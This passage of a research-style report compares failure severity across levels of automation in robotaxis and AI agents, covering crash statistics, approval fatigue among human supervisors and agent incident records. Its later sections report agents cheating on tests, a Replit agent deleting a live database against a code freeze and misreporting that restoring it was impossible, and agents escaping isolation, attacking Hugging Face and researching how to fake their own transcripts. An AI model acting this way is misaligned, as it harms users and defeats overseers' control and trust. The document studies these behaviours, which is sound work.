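| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Human drivers in the same areas | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers in the same areas | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death; 82% fewer with any injury |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All insured drivers; drivers of the newest cars | 92% fewer injury claims; 90% fewer than the newest cars |
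| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same urban areas, over 222 billion miles | 81% fewer injury crashes |

Each method involves a judgement about unreported crashes. Waymo raises the human rate for any injury because it assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, its reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for serious injuries in this way.

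Teoh and colleagues instead removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported. This left 64 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Their method relies on the companies' own crash descriptions, which may leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to reports from all operators. The model classed 7.5% of the crashes with recorded injuries as not worth reporting because the descriptions never mentioned an injury.

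The four studies still agree on a large reduction, and those omissions are much too small to explain it. But the reduction was measured in Waymo's taxis, and other Level 4 vehicles may do worse. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless operations in San Francisco. Waymo had 14 crashes per million miles, slightly fewer than human Uber drivers, who had 15.5. Cruise, a General Motors company that ended its driverless service in 2023, had about 59 in its pilot and 64 in its later service. Both companies' vehicles were Level 4 and operated in the same city, but Cruise's crashed at least four times as often per mile.

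Teoh and colleagues found 64 reportable driverless crashes for Waymo and 41 for Cruise. Cruise's lower count doesn't mean it crashed less often per mile, because it would have needed to drive about 32 million driverless miles to match Waymo's rate. Chen and Shladover's data, which cover an earlier period, include less than one million.

### How much harm does each crash do?

A fleet can have fewer injuries per mile because it crashes less often, because its crashes are milder, or both. Figures from Teoh and colleagues show that Waymo's crashes were both rarer and milder on average than human drivers' crashes. At least 14 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 22%, injured someone, compared with 37% for human drivers.

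Much of this difference may be due to empty vehicles. Nearly half of the Waymo taxis in these crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. When the taxi was occupied, 15 of 33 crashes (45%) caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. The equivalent figure for human drivers is similar, at 42%, although 33 crashes are too few for a precise comparison.

Jang found a larger difference, using more crashes and all operators. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles and 28% of the driverless ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the vehicle was occupied, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap between 66% and 28%.

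Towing could explain some of the rest. Studies often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but taxi companies also tow vehicles that can't restart their automation after a light knock. In the federal reports, tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle from 791 crashes and the other party's vehicle from 159. Including these harmless crashes makes driverless crashes look milder on average.

Waymo argues that empty taxis are unlikely to explain its whole reduction in injuries per mile, because it also has 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and its airbags work whether or not anyone is inside. This is good evidence that violent crashes are rarer, but it doesn't show that a typical crash is milder.

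The types of crash differ too. Jang found that driverless vehicles had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. In serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle usually hit the driverless one. Crash type can affect severity, since a driverless taxi that turns in front of a fast car could have a worse crash than one bumped from behind while waiting at a junction.

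There isn't enough data on deaths to compare Waymo's taxis with human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers had about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, the expected number for Waymo would be about 1.1, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths.

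### Separating the level from everything else

The best Level 2 study concentrates on freeways, while IIHS's Level 4 study and Waymo's published comparison exclude them, so the evidence for the two levels covers almost completely different driving. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than roads with intersections, but higher speeds. A direct comparison of Level 2 and Level 4 would therefore mostly reflect the difference in roads.

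Speed affects severity even when the level stays the same. Among the Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 14% of those in which the automated vehicle was stationary were serious enough to report to the police. The share rose to 43% at 11 to 44 mph and 55% at higher speeds, though the last group contained only 11 crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in crashes at Levels 3 to 5, also links the most severe outcomes to the speed environment and type of road. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage this difference explains.

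Location also matters, and the choice of comparison area can change the result. In Waymo's adjusted benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, did not correct for unreported crashes, and found nearly equal rates of 1.27 and 1.33. Waymo therefore has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by its own calculation and 76% fewer by theirs.

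Vehicle age probably explains little of Waymo's result. Newer cars have better safety equipment, but Swiss Re and Waymo found almost as large a reduction when they compared the taxis only with recent models. Maintenance is harder to assess because neither IIHS study adjusts for it. A taxi company can inspect its whole fleet on a schedule, while a private owner may put off replacing worn brakes.

Remote support could also reduce crashes without changing the driving level. Waymo's taxis can ask a person for help in unusual situations, but Waymo tells NHTSA that its driverless vehicles have no operator. Cruise reported a remote operator. NHTSA's records don't distinguish someone who gives advice from someone who steers, so researchers can't use the records to compare fleets with more and less human help.

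The result also depends on the human benchmark, which represents how people actually drive and so includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A system could beat this average and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

### Is there an order?

The evidence shows no steady rise in severity from one level to the next. Level 2 has no proven effect on crash rates, and the IIHS and HLDI studies don't measure its effect on injuries. There is no usable data for Level 3. At Level 4, Waymo has far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers, which contradicts the idea that more automation means more danger. But one company's record on city streets doesn't establish that harm falls as the level rises, especially since Cruise did much worse at the same level.

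A like-for-like comparison would change only the level. Researchers could compare one car model with a Level 2 feature on, a Level 3 feature on, and neither on, using the same freeways in similar traffic and at similar speeds. The car would have to record when each feature was active, and researchers would have to count a crash just after a handover against the feature that handed over control. If they counted injuries to people outside the car separately, they could compare the results with those for empty taxis.

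Much of the answer depends on better reporting. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, and separate driverless from supervised operation. They also want NHTSA to record injuries on the scale that US police already use, and to distinguish remote driving from remote advice. The largest gap in the data is the lack of separate mileage figures for Levels 3 and 4.

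Even then, comparing death rates would take a long time. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash before the chance of doing so by luck, at the human rate in the IIHS study, fell to 5%. A small fleet of Level 3 cars, used only in traffic jams, might take decades to drive that far.

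## What happens to human supervisors as automation increases?

Crash records can't yet show whether the middle levels of driving automation are the most dangerous. The main reason to suspect they are is that people may become poor supervisors long before anyone stops relying on them, and experiments can test this.

### Out of the loop

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and stops after two hours because half the records won't load. An engineer who typed every command would know which tables had already changed. One who only approved the agent's commands might remember some of the changes. One who was answering email instead of watching the agent would have to work it out from the logs while customers complained that they couldn't log in.

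The third engineer lacks *situation awareness*, which consists of noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Automation reduces it by taking over the work that kept the person informed. Automation also tends to fail on cases its designers didn't foresee, so the person has to take over when the job is hardest and with less recent practice.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. ("DOA" is the degree of automation.) More automation should improve results while it works and make them worse when it breaks down. Onnasch had led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that tested this idea. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and aviation. The correlations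 below run from −1, where a measure always falls as automation increases, to +1, where it always rises:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

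These figures show how consistently a measure changed, not by how much. The meta-analysis used only the rank order of the conditions in each experiment, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. A correlation of −0.34 could therefore reflect small or disastrous losses.

The losses seemed to grow particularly when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, since apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation.

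If that is right, an approval prompt is on the wrong side of the boundary, because the agent has chosen the command and the engineer can only accept or refuse it. An engineer who asks an agent for advice and then decides what to run is on the other side. Feng and colleagues' scale could put both arrangements at Level 1, so crossing the boundary that matters most for the supervisor might not change the level.

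### Does this happen to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested how people performed after a breakdown, and it found no effect either. The evidence for the trade-off among professionals was therefore weak, but few studies had tested it.

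In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in which crews of licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews' workload didn't fall, they handled failures no worse, and their situation awareness rose.

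Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a stuck valve in the plant. The software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, not what the measurements were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
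- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased.
- With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) responds to each objection and keeps the original conclusion that designers lack evidence for the trade-off in complex work. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the trade-off holds in such work is still an open question.

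The objection about the valve matters most for AI agents because a supervisor has to catch the agent's own mistakes, such as a command that deletes the wrong table, and the nuclear experiment had no equivalent. But the sceptics' point also applies to agents, since a student who learned a task an hour ago may lose track of it much faster than an engineer who has worked on the same software for years.

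### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's permission prompts lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people who have seen many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early approval rate of 93%. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

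A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which commands were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they scrutinise a plan more than a single command.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. However, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

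People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions on average. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and there were only 18 prompts, so fatigue had little time to set in. Even so, about a third of this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

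Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. Yan let another group of 35 set standing rules, such as "never" for spending money. They mostly chose "ask" and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions and approved most of the rest. Fatigue can't explain this, but people who have just written their own rules might feel that they have already made the important decisions.

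Some prompts are also hard to judge, even for an alert reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Checking the finished work instead is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no visible error. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not the ones that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so they could not use it to judge when to check more carefully.

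Specialists can also miss many of the errors agents make. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person could check whether a result made physical sense. A low share doesn't make the person redundant, because the agents might have missed the errors the person caught.

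### Experience and trust

Users of Claude Code give it more freedom as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, which suggests that some of them now watch it and step in instead of approving every step. That might be better supervision than repeatedly clicking "approve".

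In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. They found that 64% often approved at least one type this way. The figure was similar for developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code (61%) and for the others (67%). It was higher among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%).

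Wu and colleagues also compared developers' approval habits with how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. They didn't compensate with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. This is the most direct evidence that supervision weakens before anyone removes it. But the developers were describing their own habits, and trust could explain the link, since someone who trusts an agent will both give it more freedom and read fewer of its prompts.

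Fatigue also makes it hard to infer preferences from approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A tool that did might permanently allow an agent to run a type of command because its user was too tired to read the last thirty requests.

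### Could the middle levels be the most dangerous?

Weak supervision alone does not make the middle levels of a scale riskier than the top. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands and its supervisor catches 14. The other 86 still run, so the supervised agent is much riskier than it appears, but without the supervisor all 100 would run. Risk falls again at the top of the scale only if something else improves there.

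In cars, a Level 3 system relies on a person for the fallback, and that person may have stopped paying attention, while a Level 4 system must perform the fallback itself. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving experiments, found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates when they turn to other tasks, and a more automated car gives them more opportunity to do so. It is therefore plausible that risk peaks at Level 2 or 3, but nobody has demonstrated it. Crash records show no clear benefit or harm from Level 2, and Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

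The scales for AI agents don't require an agent to be more reliable or better at stopping safely at higher levels. An agent reaches Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale when its user becomes an observer. Risk could still peak below the top level if companies restricted unattended agents to harmless work and trusted supervisors to make riskier work safe. But the top level would then be safer because of the restrictions.

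Laboratory research doesn't support a peak either. The 2014 meta-analysis found no ideal degree of automation, only a risk of poor performance after a breakdown that grew as automation increased. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated flying task in which the computer either found the target and left the pilot to release the weapon, or did both. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Even at the highest level of automation in these experiments, people still had to take over or keep monitoring, so the results can't show what happens when a system no longer needs anyone.

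For coding agents, the best available comparison has a dip in the middle instead. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with an automated check that blocks commands it judges dangerous. Anthropic gave this check the same commands that the 1,053 testers saw:

| Setting, from least to most autonomous | Dangerous commands that would run, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A person approves each command | 86 |
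| An automated check reviews each command | 11 |
| No approvals or checks | 100, if nothing else stops them |

A person and the automated check together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89.0% that the check stopped alone. These results come from a company explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The check may also do worse on less obvious dangers. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

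Asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking them to approve only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a model of reviewers who tire, not on experiments with people. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands a day, ten of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 200 might be so tired that they stop only one of the ten. If a filter passes on only 20 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, a less tired reviewer might catch half of those eight and stop four. With the filter, the agent is more autonomous, since most of its commands run without approval, but it does less damage.

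The research on agents therefore supports part of the argument, because supervisors miss many mistakes and, at least in one large experiment, missed more as the prompts accumulated. Whether risk then peaks, falls or keeps rising depends on what replaces the supervisor, which autonomy levels generally don't record. A regulator who judged the safety of Claude Code's three settings by their autonomy would correctly rate the one with no checks least safe, but would rate manual approval safer than auto mode, even though manual approval let through about eight times as many dangerous commands.

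## Do records of AI agents show worse failures at higher autonomy?

Most of the experiments on supervisors used planted or simulated mistakes, so they can't show how much harm agents do in ordinary work. Agents' activity logs, scores from standard tests, and incident reports come closer to showing this. The logs cover a great deal of agent activity but contain hardly any confirmed failures. Tests measure failures, but mostly in settings where those failures can't hurt anyone. Incident reports describe real harm but rarely include the number of similar tasks that went well.

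### A million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic sampled the calls at random from its public API, the service that other companies use to build products on its Claude models.

Claude itself gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. Some of the clusters it lists as extreme on one score or the other are:

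| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

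An agent with little autonomy can be more harmful than one with a lot. Data handled by an agent that fetches medical records on request could do real damage if it leaked, while a highly autonomous agent that sends meeting reminders all day would probably cause nothing worse than a missed meeting.

Anthropic plots every cluster by its average risk and average autonomy. Most actions are low-risk, autonomy varies much more widely, and only a few clusters are high in both. This is weak evidence that companies keep dangerous work away from autonomous agents, because the overlap would be small even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. For example, if 10% of clusters were high-risk and 20% were highly autonomous, only 2% would be expected to be both. The study therefore offers no support for the idea that the most autonomous work is generally the riskiest, and little for the opposite idea.

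About 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, so an irreversible action need not be serious. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because when Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those of "no person involved" were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved.

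### What a model can and can't score

Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement of the context rather than rigid criteria for each score. It therefore recommends using the scores to compare actions, not to decide how dangerous any one action is. Its researchers also could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, so they checked the method against internal data where they could.

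One model also scored both risk and autonomy from the same text. If Claude tends to rate an action as riskier when nobody seems to be watching, the two scores will rise together whatever the real danger is. People who score both might well have the same bias, but a study could have different people score risk and autonomy.

Claude's ratings also relied on guesses about what happened outside the text. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, which may be why trading scores only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic also believes many of the data thefts were security tests. If so, some of the points in the high-risk, high-autonomy corner of the chart represent harmless exercises.

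The scores also reflect what an agent did, not everything it had permission to do. A rare high-risk call barely raises a cluster's average. A cluster with 99 calls at a risk of 1 and one at 10 averages 1.09. Because the sample consists of calls, an agent that edits a file 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer.

The risk score is a judgement about what could go wrong. The study doesn't count actual failures, so it can't show whether autonomous agents fail more often or more severely. The study is more useful as a measure of exposure, which the other records lack.

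It also reports that people were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If unsupervised agents turned out to fail more often, the reason might be harder tasks rather than the lack of supervision.

A comparison over time can mislead in the other direction, by making greater autonomy appear to improve performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the product was also improving, and a better agent needs less intervention, so these figures are no evidence that a weak agent would do better if left alone.

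### Cheating in tests

Tests avoid some of these problems because the tester decides what each agent has to do. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes what counts as cheating: interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or doing something that was off limits. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The results differ enormously:

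| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place in the ranking means little. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

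Gray Swan tests each new model on tasks that Gray Swan sets, so all the models faced the same kind of work. Whether they also worked at the same autonomy level depends on the tools, instructions and supervision each model had. If Gray Swan kept those the same, agents at a single level can differ nearly eightyfold in how often they cheat. A buyer who knew only the level would then not know most of what determines how likely an agent is to cheat.

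That wouldn't prove that autonomy has no effect. To measure its effect, testers would have to run the same model with different amounts of supervision, but the tracker compares different models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range in its tests of hacking skills. The five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, cheating in 67 of 475 runs. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used another AI model to detect cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so their percentages aren't comparable.

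The same models can cheat at different rates in different circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating neighbour would not normally change an agent's autonomy level.

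### Why cheating is not severity

A cheating rate gives every run in which an agent cheats the same weight, however much harm the cheating does. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Programmers can usually regenerate the contents of a build cache, so in a real company the other team might lose an afternoon. If an agent deleted the only copy of a customer database to free up space, it could ruin the company.

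An agent can also fail without cheating. It can misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder, or follow malicious instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or email (an attack called indirect prompt injection). Google's newest Gemini models cheat more than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the most resistant to these attacks in Gray Swan's test.

The cheating figures may deserve to be taken more seriously. Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the larger problems come in settings with higher stakes. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If that holds generally, a model with a high cheating rate is a worse choice for dangerous work. But this is still a claim about how likely the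 model is to misbehave, and the amount of damage depends on where its user deploys it.

### A deleted database and a hacked company

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs programs for its users. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a "code freeze", despite instructions to change nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that restoring an earlier version was impossible, but Lemkin tried and succeeded.

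The agent's autonomy level is hard to state. Lemkin had instructed it to get permission for every change, which is close to Level 1 on the scale from Feng and colleagues, but the software's settings let it run the command alone, which is closer to Level 4 or 5. The freeze depended entirely on the agent complying with a written request. An incident analyst would record a severe failure at low autonomy if they went by the instructions, but at high autonomy if they went by the settings.

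The agent also had permission to alter the live database while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The loss was temporary because an earlier version existed and the restore function worked, and neither depended on how closely Lemkin was watching.

A year later, a much larger incident began while agents at OpenAI were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, in isolated environments without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what happened between 7 and 13 July 2026.

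About 1,200 agents got around their isolation and communicated on an unauthorized message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

A person can't have approved each message or file, because they averaged one every nine seconds for a week. The agents were therefore highly autonomous in practice, though their intended permissions were narrow. OpenAI relied on isolation as a safeguard, and the isolation failed. This case is the best evidence in these records for the reply that an autonomous agent's permissions may not stay fixed, because the harm came from access that nobody meant to give.

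But it is a poor fit for any scale that grades agents one at a time, because such scales have no level for what agents achieve together. These agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to inform the rest. About 500 of the 1,200 didn't join the attack, so agents in similar conditions again behaved differently.

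METR investigated how the agents behaved, not what the attack cost. Its investigation left out OpenAI's planned remediation and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it can't be used to compare the recovery with Replit's.

The investigators also found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had built working prototypes for faking tool calls. Incident researchers rely heavily on such logs, so if agents could alter them reliably, the most serious failures might be the worst documented.

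### Counting incidents

Two incidents can't establish a trend, but larger collections exist. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both.

Both grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The scale runs from no oversight, for an agent that stayed within its task, to an active investigation by people at the top. This helps in designing monitoring systems but doesn't measure harm. An agent that openly deleted a hospital's records might get a lower grade than one that worked hard to hide a trivial shortcut.

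Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* does grade harm. The project collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and an AI model sorted them by kind and severity:

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
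| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

These are users' own accounts, which nobody has verified. The project's categories cover what the agent did, such as destructive actions (622 reports) or credential misuse (49), but not how much autonomy it had. METR's catalogue grades neither harm nor autonomy level, and this project grades only harm, so neither can show whether failures get worse as autonomy rises.

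Adding autonomy levels to the reports would be a large job. Someone would have to work out from each post whether the user had approval prompts switched on, which angry users often don't mention. Even a detailed account can support two answers, as in the Replit case.

### Which failures become public

The bigger obstacle is selective reporting. METR's catalogue takes 24 of its 44 incidents from public documents, and 21 of those from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more than its competitors', because a company that publishes detailed accounts of its failures will have more incidents in the catalogue than one that publishes none. METR also selected the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating.

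Selective reporting can create an apparent link between autonomy and severity where none exists. Suppose supervised and unattended agents each fail 1,000 times, and ten of the failures in each group are severe. Users report every severe failure, but they report 10% of the minor failures by supervised agents and only 2% of those by unattended agents, because they notice fewer of them. The public record then has 109 failures by supervised agents, of which 9% are severe, and about 30 by unattended agents, of which a third are severe. Unattended agents' failures look nearly four times as likely to be severe, although the true rate is 1% in both groups.

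Incident records could also underrepresent severe failures, because companies have more reason to keep quiet about them than about trivial ones. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI appears to have known about it for many months before it became public. Anyone counting incidents during those months would have missed one of the three that Moody considers major.

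Failure counts for agents, like crash counts for cars, are hard to compare across autonomy levels without knowing how much each level is used. Suppose 100 users report that a coding agent deleted their files, and 60 of them had automatic approval switched on. If the 100 users resembled new users of Claude Code, who switch it on in about 20% of sessions, deletions would be six times as common per session with automatic approval as without it. If they resembled experienced users, who switch it on in about 40% of sessions, deletions would be only 2.25 times as common. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

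The companies that run the agents can answer this question better than anyone reading public posts. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, including when the user interrupts. It could count how many sessions per thousand ended with someone restoring deleted files under each approval setting, and compare sessions with similar tasks and access. It would still have to find the failures that users never noticed.

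## What predicts the severity of a failure better than the autonomy level?

Records of AI agents are still too incomplete to show which properties make a failure severe. Safety engineers have long had a similar problem, because they must judge a hazard before it hurts anyone. They usually assign an *integrity level*, a grade of required safety engineering based on an analysis of the hazard. A higher grade requires more rigorous design and testing.

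### Grading one hazard

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Its integrity levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is "quality management" (QM), for hazards that need no special safety measures. The level depends on three estimates:

| Estimate | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how badly a crash would hurt people | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
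| Exposure: how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault is dangerous | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability: whether the people involved could react in time to avoid harm | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

Exposure has a narrower meaning here than the total miles or hours of use that a crash rate requires.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US government, applies the method to a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard is that the system steers too little and the car leaves the road. In the example, the car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway and hits a rigid obstacle. People could die, so severity is S3. Cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this kind of driving, so exposure is E4.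 The driver isn't paying attention and probably couldn't recover, so controllability is C3.

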